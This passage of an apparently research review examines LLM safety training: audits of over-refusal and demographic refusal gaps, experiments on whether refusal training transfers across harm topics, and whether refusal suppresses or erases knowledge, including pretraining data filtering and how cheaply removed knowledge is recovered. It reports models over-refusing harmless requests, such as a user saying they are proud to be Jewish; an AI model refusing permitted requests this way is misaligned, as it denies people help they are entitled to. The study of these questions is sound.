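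That conclusion is too strong. The correlation matches the OR-Bench results alone, and it depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.40, so models that over-refused more tended to comply less with harmful requests. With only 20 models, even that could be chance. The table does support the weaker claim that you can't tell whether a model is safe from its refusal rate alone.

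The audit also compares demographic groups, which requires an adjustment for the mix of requests. If a larger share of the requests about one group is toxic, a model will refuse more of them without being more sensitive to that group. For each group, the researchers therefore calculated

adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on toxic requests × share of toxic requests in the whole test) + (refusal rate on harmless requests × share of harmless requests in the whole test).

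This adjustment gives every group the same mix of toxic and non-toxic requests. The same method would remove the gap in the earlier example of violence and advice, because the model would refuse 77.5% of requests on both topics if half the requests on each were severe. In the audit, the adjustment changed refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model. But it uses only two levels of toxicity, so it can't correct for one group's toxic requests being more toxic than another's.

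The researchers conclude that models protect prominent racial and religious groups well but protect disabled people less well, and they suspect that gaps in the training data are the cause. Their clearest example is Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of toxic ToxiGen prompts overall. But DeepSeek-R1 7B had its highest rate of unsafe answers, 0.59%, on prompts about Jewish people, which doesn't fit this conclusion.

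Many of the gaps are also tiny. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 0.20% for prompts about women, 0.19% for Jewish people, 0.17% for Chinese people, 0.05% for LGBTQ people and 0.04% for Muslims. The largest of these gaps is 0.16 percentage points, or fewer than two answers per thousand.

The choice of judge matters more than that. Llama 3.1 8B's overall harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 1.12% with Qwen2.5 32B. When real failures are this rare, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce the whole difference. So these figures don't establish that Llama 3.1 8B protects any of the five groups less well than the others.

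The judges agreed much more on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99 across models and tests) than on harmful compliance (0.36). They differed mainly over answers that combined a warning with some help. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements and sided with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts add up to more than 50, so the check must have used a looser standard of agreement than the one that identified the disagreements.

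This makes the audit's findings on over-refusal of prompts about particular groups more credible. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish.

The audit's last main finding is that refusal patterns stay stable within a family of models, but the Llama family is a poor example of this. The researchers cite the small rise in over-refusal on ToxiGen, from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was 17.1% in Llama 3 8B, which came out between those two.

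### Findings that survive

Different developers' models do differ on some topics, and the evidence least affected by measurement problems comes from comparing models on the same requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Claude Opus 4.6 declined 92% of the requests for defamatory text and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 17%. Unequal severity can't explain the gap because both models received the same 13 requests, and judging errors could explain it only if they were enormous for one model but not the other.

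Comparisons of the same topics before and after a change in training are also fairly reliable. For example, Kumar and colleagues tested their modified training method on the same requests with the same judge, so the improvement on thinly covered topics is probably real. Their ranking of topics is less reliable because the requests on different topics may differ in severity.

Models really do refuse few requests for professional advice. The low refusal rate appears in both AIR-Bench and SORRY-Bench, and judges rarely disagree about what counts as a refusal. But it is poor evidence that safety training failed on advice, since many of the requests may deserve an answer.

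The evidence that models lose safety first on fraud and political campaigning is weaker because the two main studies used the same 30 requests per topic.

The order of the topics in the middle of the rankings is unreliable. By the usual statistical standards, about ten requests per topic are enough to detect a gap as large as that between 95% for violent crimes and 47% for advice, but detecting a gap between 80% and 70% takes about 290.

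## Does safety training on one topic carry over to others?

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests using only examples about harassment, then tests it on requests about chemical weapons. If models learn about harm one topic at a time, as the strictest version of the coverage view holds, the model should answer almost as readily as before. If safety training strengthens a general habit of refusing, the model should now refuse most of the chemical weapons requests. Ordinary safety training can't separate the two views because it includes some examples on nearly every topic, so both views predict improvement everywhere.

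### Leaving a topic out

The ideal experiment starts from a helpful-only model, since a model that already refuses has little room to improve. Researchers would train one copy on safety examples about topic A and another on the same number about topic B, then test both on B. With unequal numbers, the effect of a larger dataset could be mistaken for better transfer. Researchers would also remove any example that belongs to both topics. For instance, a request for malware that steals medical records would teach a model something about privacy even in a dataset about hacking.

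The result can be a single number, with both falls measured on topic B:

transfer = fall in harmful answers after training on A ÷ fall in harmful answers after training on B.

If training on A cuts harmful answers about B from 90% to 30%, and training on B cuts them from 90% to 10%, transfer is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Transfer would be near 0 under the strict coverage view and near 1 under the general-habit view.

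A model that refused everything would also score about 1, so researchers need to test harmless requests too. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests, one version's unsafe answers on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. That version also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the researchers say they can't separate the gain in safety from the over-refusal.

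Even when a model refuses only harmful-looking requests, its refusals might have little to do with harm. In the experiment on stock refusals, Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on harmful requests it had not seen in training. The fixed refusal carried over to these requests, but so did the unrelated fixed sentence. A model can evidently learn to give the same answer to a whole class of requests, whatever that answer is.

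### Local and global harms

An early experiment of this kind divided harms by culture instead of topic. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write roughly 7,400 harmful requests. The writers marked a request as global if people anywhere would recognise the harm, and as local if understanding the harm required cultural knowledge. One local example is a request to explain why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education.

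The researchers trained versions of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, with safety examples about only global harms, only local harms or both. These examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest was general. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers that each kind of training removed when supervised training was followed by DPO.

| Training | Local harms removed | Global harms removed |
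|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59% | 66% |
| Local only | 71% | 78% |
| Both | 60% | 64% |

Training on local harms reduced global harms more than training on global harms did. With supervised training alone, the advantage was smaller, with reductions of 70% and 65%. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on both kinds of harm to the original model's on 71% of ordinary requests, so the models didn't simply refuse everything.

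This was encouraging evidence for transfer, but weak evidence for transfer between topics, because a local harm and a global harm can both be hate speech. GPT-4, which also judged harmfulness, was lenient. In a sample, human annotators found roughly twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did.

### Training on harassment or illegal acts alone

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the ideal experiment in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They trained Mistral 7B, a small base model, on ordinary instructions to make a helpful-only model. This model gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 HarmBench requests, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

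They wrote the safety examples with a method based on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles, or constitution. Hermes 3 405B, a much larger model, revised the helpful-only model's harmful answers over several rounds. The researchers did this with four different constitutions. Three came from ethical theories that judge actions by their consequences, by duty or by the virtues they express. The fourth told the model to subordinate itself to human authority. A model following any of the four would refuse to explain how to ruin a coworker's reputation, but for different reasons.

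For each constitution, the researchers trained three models, each on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered a broad mix of topics for the first model, only harassment for the second, and only illegal acts for the third.

They also chose one distant topic to keep out of each narrow dataset. The researchers used Claude and Gemini to check 700 harassment requests for anything chemical or biological, and removed the two they found. They checked 700 requests about illegal acts for misinformation in the same way and found none.

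The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged across the four constitutions. Bold marks the topics the researchers kept out of training.

| Topic tested | Requests | Helpful-only | Broad mix | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 98 | 10 | **39** | 9 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 89 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| Harassment | 21 | 86 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
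| General harm | 18 | 96 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 93 | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 91 | 9 | 27 | **20** |
| All topics | 240 | 92 | 9 | 25 | 13 |

All eight narrow models were much safer than the helpful-only model. The least safe of the eight, trained on harassment under the subordinate constitution, gave harmful answers to 36% of requests, 56 percentage points lower than the helpful-only model. But under every constitution, both narrow models were less safe overall than the broad one.

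The results on the left-out topics varied with the constitution:

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, broad mix | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, broad mix | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 13.8 | 31.9 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Duty | 7.6 | 36.7 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Virtue | 8.6 | 44.3 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Subordination | 10.5 | 44.3 | 24.1 | 28.9 |

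Del Pinal and colleagues didn't train a model only on chemical and biological requests or only on misinformation, so the comparison here is with the broad mix. On average, training on harassment alone produced about 67% of the broad mix's improvement on chemical and biological requests, and training on illegal acts alone produced about 86% of the broad mix's improvement on misinformation. The strict coverage view can't explain figures this high, especially since harassment has so little in common with chemical and biological requests.

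The range of topics covered in safety training still made a large difference. The harassment-only models gave harmful answers to 39% of chemical and biological requests, which is nearly four times the broad models' rate and too high for release.

The models trained on illegal acts did as well as the broadly trained ones on chemical and biological requests, but this is weaker evidence of transfer. The researchers screened that training data only for misinformation, so it could include examples about drugs or poisons. The test category is also wider than its name suggests. One published example is a question about where to buy party drugs, which a model could easily learn to refuse from examples about crime.

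Training on a variety of topics seems to help even on a topic that a narrow model was trained on heavily. Under all four constitutions, the broad models gave fewer harmful answers about illegal activities than the illegal-only models, although their training included fewer examples on that topic. If models learned each topic separately, the illegal-only models should have done better. However, the gaps were only 1.5 to 4.6 points, so chance may account for some of them.

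### What the experiment left out

Del Pinal and colleagues excluded HarmBench's copyright requests because even their broadly trained models did badly on them, as did larger models with full safety training. They suspect that their training data had too few good examples on copyright, or that some of the constitutions handle it poorly.

Leaving out topics like copyright was reasonable for comparing constitutions, but it makes transfer look more general than it is. A general habit of refusing may not extend to copyright, perhaps because a request for song lyrics doesn't seem harmful. Including such a topic would have been a good test of the view that safety training teaches a general habit.

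Del Pinal and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal could explain some of the improvement. The 500 helpful answers in each dataset make blanket refusal less likely, but a model can answer ordinary questions and still refuse a harmless request to kill a Python process. They also didn't train a model on the helpful answers alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the safety examples.

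The differences between constitutions are less certain than the overall effect. Each rate comes from one model, which the researchers trained once and sampled five times per request. Their significance tests treat those five answers as independent, which makes small gaps look more reliable than they are. The drop from the helpful-only model is far too large for this to matter.

### A habit or a character

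Del Pinal and colleagues offer a different account of why safety training carries over. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training may bring out one of these characters instead of teaching isolated rules. Other researchers had already found that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on many others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Del Pinal and colleagues call the beneficial version emergent alignment.

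To test this, they asked the models to agree or disagree with 360 statements about ethics. The helpful-only model agreed with about as many statements favouring duty (63%) as statements favouring the greatest happiness (61%). After training only on harassment, the consequentialist model agreed with 32% of the duty statements and 84% of the happiness statements, while the duty-based model agreed with 96% and 35%. The training examples were refusals and advice about bullying, so the models carried over more than a willingness to refuse.

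The results for the subordinate constitution were less clear, and the training answers were often explicit about their ethical theory. A model trained on hundreds of answers about "inviolable dignity" might endorse similar phrases without having taken on a character. Still, a general habit of refusing can't by itself explain why the models' ethical opinions changed in different directions.

The constitution also affected how well safety transferred. Among the broad models, the virtue model was the safest, giving harmful answers to 4.4% of requests, compared with 7.8% for the consequentialist model. Among the harassment-only models, the virtue model was less safe than the consequentialist one, giving harmful answers to 22.0% of requests compared with 18.5%. So transfer may depend on the reasons in the training answers as well as the topics of the requests.

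### Installing refusal for one category

A second experiment, from February 2026, started with chat models that had already been through safety training. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for a way to make a model refuse more on one topic without retraining all of it. They found the parts of the network that most influence refusal on that topic, computed a change to those weights from 700 requests, and added it to the model:

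new weights = original weights + strength × change.

The change usually affected less than 5% of the weights. The researchers chose its strength separately for each topic and model, to make the model refuse as many harmful requests as possible while refusing fewer than 10% of harmless ones (15% for health and legal requests).

They edited six small Llama and Gemma models for five topics and tested each edited model on all of SORRY-Bench. The table gives the refusal rates for Gemma 3 4B in percent. Each column after the first two shows the model edited for one topic, and bold marks the results where the model was tested on the topic it was edited for.

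| Topic tested | Before | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 64 | **93** | 85 | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| Hate and related topics | 65 | 93 | **84** | 91 | 86 | 94 |
| Health advice | 10 | 60 | 60 | **50** | 50 | 70 |
| Legal advice and related topics | 30 | 95 | 55 | 70 | **75** | 80 |
| Sexual content and related topics | 70 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 90 | **98** |
| All 44 topics | 55 | 87 | 77 | 87 | 79 | 86 |

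Every edit increased refusals on every topic in the table, but the edit targeting a given topic was usually no better on that topic than the others. It worked best only for sexual content. The model edited for hate had the lowest refusal rate on hate of the five edited models, and the model edited for crime refused more requests for legal advice than the model edited for legal advice.

Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. It already refused 75% of all requests, and the five edits raised this to between 88% and 96%. The model edited for crime refused every request in the legal group, up from 65%.

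In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the crime edit raised refusals in the legal group only from 5% to 15%, and the legal edit raised them only to 10%. These small gains may be because a small model is bad at recognising harmful requests for legal advice, whatever the training topic, rather than because training failed to transfer.

This is the best evidence for a general habit of refusing, and it covers advice, the topic that finished models refuse least. But a topic may still need examples of its own. These models had been through their developers' safety training, which probably covered all five topics, so the edits may only have lowered a threshold that the models already had.

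The requests used for the edits also differ from those in most safety tests because they include some that few people would consider harmful, such as asking for three terms that define a court verdict or three words about feeling unwell. A model that learns to refuse such mild requests should readily refuse worse ones on any topic. This might explain why the edit for health advice raised refusals about crime as much as the edit for crime did.

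Over-refusal is a smaller problem here than in the political experiment. The edited versions of Gemma 3 4B refused between 1% and 11% of harmless requests, up from 0.4%. But one published example of a harmless request is for three adjectives that describe a day, so this test is much easier than XSTest.

The researchers also tried ordinary training on the same topics, using about 700 refusals from one category and no harmless examples. The six models then refused at least 93% of harmful requests, but also 19% to 99% of harmless ones. Gemma 3 4B, when trained only on refusals from the legal category, refused 91% of harmless requests.

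The test is uneven, with only ten requests for health advice and one SORRY-Bench category shared by the hate and sexual groups. The researchers also didn't remove overlap between the topics used for the edits and those in the test, and they ran each experiment once.

### Shared parts of the model

Kasliwal and colleagues think the edits transfer because different topics use many of the same parts of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected the 20% of eligible parts that most affected refusal for each topic. On average, two topics' selections shared about 73% of their parts, whereas random selections of that size would share about 20%. Some of this overlap may come from the method, which used the same refusal phrases for every topic and so could pick out parts that help produce those phrases.

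An experiment on harmful answers rather than refusals also found that topics share parts of the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified a set of weights, at most about 0.001% of the total, that contributed to harmful answers on one topic. Removing the weights found for malware also greatly reduced harmful answers about hate speech, physical harm and adult content. They filtered out requests that belonged to both topics in each pair.

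This makes it more plausible that training on one topic could affect others, but removing weights isn't training. Removing the weights also affected harmless requests on nearby subjects, as the altered models refused ordinary questions about financial advice more often.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used the leave-one-out design to test a safeguard. The safeguard uses models trained on harmful examples to screen new training data for harmful text. The researchers left privacy out of those examples, then added harmful privacy examples to the new training data. The resulting model was still much safer than one trained without the safeguard, which suggests that harmful text about privacy resembles harmful text about other topics closely enough for the safeguard to detect it.

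### How much transfer each view allows

The strict coverage view allows almost no transfer, and these experiments rule it out. A looser version allows transfer between similar topics, such as crime and drugs, but less transfer as topics become less similar. The harassment-only models partly fit this version, since they gave more harmful answers about chemical and biological subjects than about illegal activities. But they still achieved two-thirds of the broad models' improvement on a topic that seems very different from harassment. A defender of the coverage view would have to accept that a few hundred examples on almost any serious harm produce much of the improvement, and that coverage mainly determines the rest.

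The strict general-habit view, by contrast, predicts that the training topic should hardly matter. That prediction fits the edited chat models quite well, but not the models that started out helpful-only. After training on harassment, those models gave four times as many harmful answers about chemical and biological subjects as they did after training on illegal acts.

The version with a separate threshold for each topic allows anything from partial to nearly complete transfer. Training could strengthen refusals in general while leaving some topics harder to recognise as harmful. This is what we would expect from Park and colleagues' finding that models have both a general signal for harm and weaker signals for particular topics. This version could also explain why the two main experiments differ. A finished chat model has already learned to recognise many harms, so a little more training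 can increase refusals on every topic, while a helpful-only model may have to learn some of that recognition from examples. But a view this flexible is hard to refute unless we specify in advance which topics should benefit least.

Training worked less well on some topics, even with equal coverage. Kasliwal and colleagues used 700 requests for every topic and tested each edited version of Gemma 3 4B on new requests on the topic used for its edit. The crime and hate models each refused 91% of these requests, but the health model refused only 52% and the legal model 37%. Coverage can't explain that gap, but the mildness of the health and legal requests might, since a model that refused most of them would probably refuse many harmless requests too.

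The two main experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Del Pinal and colleagues tried only two narrow training topics and one training method on one base model, and properly filtered only two pairs of topics. Nobody in these experiments trained a helpful-only model on everything except political campaigning, gambling or financial advice. Those topics would be better tests than chemical weapons because their harm is less obvious.

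## Is the capability removed or only withheld?

A refusal looks the same whether training has erased the model's knowledge or only suppressed it, so researchers have to test for the knowledge itself.

If training erased knowledge of a topic, the model should be less accurate on that topic when it does answer. A fair test compares accuracy on the same questions before and after training, because a model that starts refusing hard questions can look more accurate than it did before. Suppose a model gets 90% of 60 easy questions right and 30% of 40 hard ones, or 66% overall. Training then lowers its accuracy on the easy questions to 80% and makes it refuse all the hard ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 66% to 80%, even though it got worse at the easy questions.

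If training only suppressed the knowledge, the right answer should still be detectable inside the model when it refuses. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible first fragment of text. Even when a refusal is far more likely, fragments that would begin an answer get some probability, and researchers can check whether the right one gets more than the wrong ones.

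### Predictions behind a refusal

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, applied both tests to knowledge of public opinion in the Middle East and North Africa. They gave 26 models 864 questions from two large surveys, with 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries. The models ranged from base models to finished ones such as GPT-5, and five specialised in Arabic. In most versions of the prompt, the model had to answer for a particular country on the survey's own scale.

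The researchers sorted the questions into three tiers by how likely safety training was to affect them. The 47 benign questions covered subjects such as the importance of family, and the 788 moderate ones involved values that developers don't usually target directly. The 29 sensitive questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

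They scored each answer by its distance from the average human answer in that country:

accuracy = 1 − (distance from the survey average ÷ length of the scale).

A scale from 1 to 4 has a length of 3, so an answer of 2 scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 when the survey average is 3.

When a model refused, the researchers took the first fragment's probabilities for the valid answers, scaled them to total 100% and calculated the average answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusing model gave probabilities of 2%, 3%, 4% and 1% to the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other 90% to fragments that begin a refusal. After scaling, the four answers have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%, and their average is 2.4. If the survey average is 2.7, the hidden prediction scores 0.9.

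When instruction-tuned models did answer, the option with the highest probability matched their actual answer 92.5% of the time. So the method works well for answers, but we can't check it the same way for refusals, because there is no answer to compare.

### Accuracy behind refusals and in answers

Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. Across all models, the hidden predictions behind refusals of sensitive questions scored 0.718, slightly better than the 0.690 for the answers models gave. The hidden predictions were more accurate than the given answers in 19 of the 23 models trained beyond the base stage.

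Comparing refusals and answers to the same question is more informative, because models might happen to refuse questions that are easier to predict. This comparison favoured the hidden predictions by 0.025, less than a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The benign questions showed no significant gap. Suppression only requires the hidden predictions to be about as good as the open answers, and they were.

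It is less clear how much knowledge these scores represent. A model that always chose the middle of the scale would score at least 0.5 on every question, so 0.7 is not impressive. Zahraei and colleagues also found that, for most models, the hidden predictions fitted the country in the prompt little or no better than they fitted other countries. The models that refuse may therefore retain rough information about opinion across the region, rather than specific information about Qatar or Morocco.

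OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from every stage of training, allows a test for erasure.

| Training stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised training | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled between supervised training and the final stage, while accuracy rose and then held steady. If training had erased the capability, accuracy should have fallen. The base model's 20.5% refusal rate probably includes many failures to follow the instructions.

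Selective refusal could have kept accuracy up, as in the example with easy and hard questions. One way to check is to compare only the questions that all four versions of the smaller OLMo 3 7B answered. On those questions, accuracy rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference training. However, the training stages also made the models better at following instructions, which could hide a small loss of knowledge.

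GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, and it was the most accurate of the 26 models on the sensitive questions. Safety training therefore does not have to make a model refuse more often on sensitive topics.

### Suppressed answers and wrong answers

A model can also fail on a sensitive topic because it has inaccurate information about what people think, which Zahraei and colleagues call representational bias. The table gives average results for the instruction-tuned models when prompted to answer as someone from the country.

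| Topic | Questions | Refused | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

Models refused LGBTQ+ questions almost twice as often as gender equality questions, but their accuracy was 0.58 on both topics. The researchers describe LGBTQ+ questions as the typical case of suppression, where models often refuse but are reasonably accurate when they answer, and gender equality as the typical case of bias, where models answer readily and badly. Their figures support the difference in refusals but not the difference in accuracy. Domestic violence is a better example of suppression, with a fairly high refusal rate and the best accuracy in the table.

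The researchers also classified the 29 questions individually. They counted 11 as suppression, including two of the three LGBTQ+ questions, and nine as bias, most of them about gender equality. Models did well on the other nine. Very poor answers to the third LGBTQ+ question may have pulled down that topic's average, which is weak evidence either way because it covers only three questions.

The distinction between suppression and bias is still useful. Making a model refuse less can improve its answers if the predictions it withholds are accurate, but would produce more wrong answers if they are not.

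### A small effect, and signs of some erasure

The finding about hidden predictions depends on 29 questions that the researchers chose themselves. They then had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity and tested the top quarter, 222 questions that included the original 29. On this wider set, the average gap in accuracy between hidden predictions and open answers vanished. The full spread of the hidden predictions was still closer than that of the open answers to the spread of human answers, but by less than half as much as before. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that suppression is specific to topics that safety training targets directly. That may be right, but a small effect that disappears in a larger sample could also be partly luck.

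The hidden predictions are also sensitive to the question's format. In one model, Tulu 3 8B, reversing the order of the answer options changed a question's score by 0.147 on average, about six times the gap of 0.025. The researchers therefore don't rely on the hidden prediction for any single question.

Mislabelled refusals were less of a problem. Human annotators found that 136 of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, often a number after a long disclaimer. Excluding answers that looked like this raised the gap from 0.025 to 0.030.

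The researchers also varied the strength of the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, which moved its refusal rate on 20 questions from 0% to 100%. But the unaltered model refused only three of the 20, so the result mostly confirms that the direction can cause refusals and gives little evidence that the model withholds knowledge when it refuses.

Some of the study's evidence points to erasure as well as the suppression named in its subtitle, *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. Zahraei and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect differences between countries from the models' activations. The signal was present in early layers but reversed in late ones, as if training had partly counteracted it. They didn't run this test on a base model, so the reversal may predate safety training. Their most cautious conclusion is that training both suppresses and erases knowledge,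 and that suppression is the larger effect on sensitive questions.

Public opinion is also a poor stand-in for dangerous skills, because a hidden prediction in this study is a single number on a scale, while writing malware takes many correct steps. A promising first fragment of malware wouldn't show that the model knew the rest. The more relevant finding for dangerous skills, noted in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), is that the capability generally remains intact once a model's refusals are gone.

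### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning about a topic by deleting text on it before pretraining. This isn't safety fine-tuning, but it gives researchers models that really are ignorant of the topic, which they can compare with models that refuse.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to study knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two key terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final part. A milder version also used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents in the final part.

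To check whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25% on it, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that knew nothing could appear to know a fair amount. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The researchers observed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

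The filtered models lacked facts about dangerous biology, but they could still understand and use those facts to answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

A filter at Anthropic had a smaller effect. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above random guessing. If guessing scores 25%, that margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Results on general knowledge, code and prose stayed about the same.

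Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text as a stand-in for weapons text because small models contain too little knowledge of weapons for such tests. Their method removes individual fragments of medical text and keeps the rest of each document. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering slightly lowered its performance in biology and did not lower it in other subjects.

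When asked about health, the filtered models mostly produced nonsense or confident errors, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model that has lost a capability but hasn't learned to refuse fails in this way.

Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical fragments refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and it refused hardly any ordinary requests. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions on a topic it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford think it learns to recognise unfamiliar text, which would also explain why the filtered models had trouble telling one medical field from another.

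Filtering whole documents worked less well here. The resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Lost and recoverable knowledge

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) compares four ways of removing medical knowledge. The first filters documents and the second filters fragments. The third, RMU, starts with the document-filtered model and tries to make it unlearn medicine after pretraining. The fourth, the paper's own method, also starts from filtered documents but regularly interrupts pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

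The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much less probable the correct answers to test questions were than with an unfiltered model. Higher numbers mean a larger drop. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed in further training to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Text needed (million fragments) |
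|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Filtering fragments | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents and training against medical text | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

Low accuracy alone doesn't establish that knowledge has been erased, so a better test also measures how much further training it takes to bring the knowledge back. The RMU model had the lowest accuracy on medical questions, but most of the extra damage disappeared early in further training, and the model needed only about 1.5 times as much medical text to recover as the one with document filtering alone. The model trained against medical text needed 20 times as much.

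Every method also made the models worse at biology, and the loss there was several times the loss in general subjects. Refusal training has a similar side effect when models refuse harmless biology requests, but a model that lacks the knowledge can't help even a trusted user.

None of these methods made the loss permanent. Even 2.09 million fragments are only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on much more text about the missing subject, up to 300 million fragments, which is over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one study measured how well models predict medical text and the other how well they answer questions.

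*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a loss can be easy to reverse. The researchers trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text and left out proteins from viruses. The largest models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. So filtering, like refusal training, can work unevenly within one topic.

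Further training on the missing proteins restored the models' performance for at most about $80 in computing. But O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for dangerous biology would be getting good data, because it takes experts to assemble and could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

A developer may also want to remove knowledge for some users but keep it for others. Roland and colleagues gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. During pretraining, text on each topic mainly changed that topic's module. Switching off a module made the model behave much like one trained without that topic's text, and the developer could leave the virology module on for a virologist. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method, which confines a topic to chosen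 weights so that the developer can erase them later.

### Topics that filtering can't remove

Filtering training data seems to work for facts and much less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes it. Toxic language needs no specialised knowledge, and a model can produce it after reading few examples. In two earlier studies, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes less robust after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because they were worse at recognising what they should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

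If this is right, developers can try to erase a model's knowledge of biological weapons or some kinds of hacking, but not its ability to harass, defame or write propaganda, because writing a persuasive lie takes the same skill as writing a persuasive letter. For these kinds of harmful writing, they will have to rely on teaching the model to refuse, or on controls outside it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web text instead of only deleting it, partly because deletion leaves gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, they turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They also added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. In a small model, these and other measures cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. This approach changed how the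 model tended to respond while deliberately preserving much of its knowledge.

OpenAI already filters out text on some topics. It told users of its 2025 open-weight model that it had removed harmful pretraining text, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6 also describes filtering to reduce personal information. But companies publish few details of what they remove, so if a finished model has little knowledge of a dangerous area of biology, outsiders usually can't tell whether safety fine-tuning contributed.
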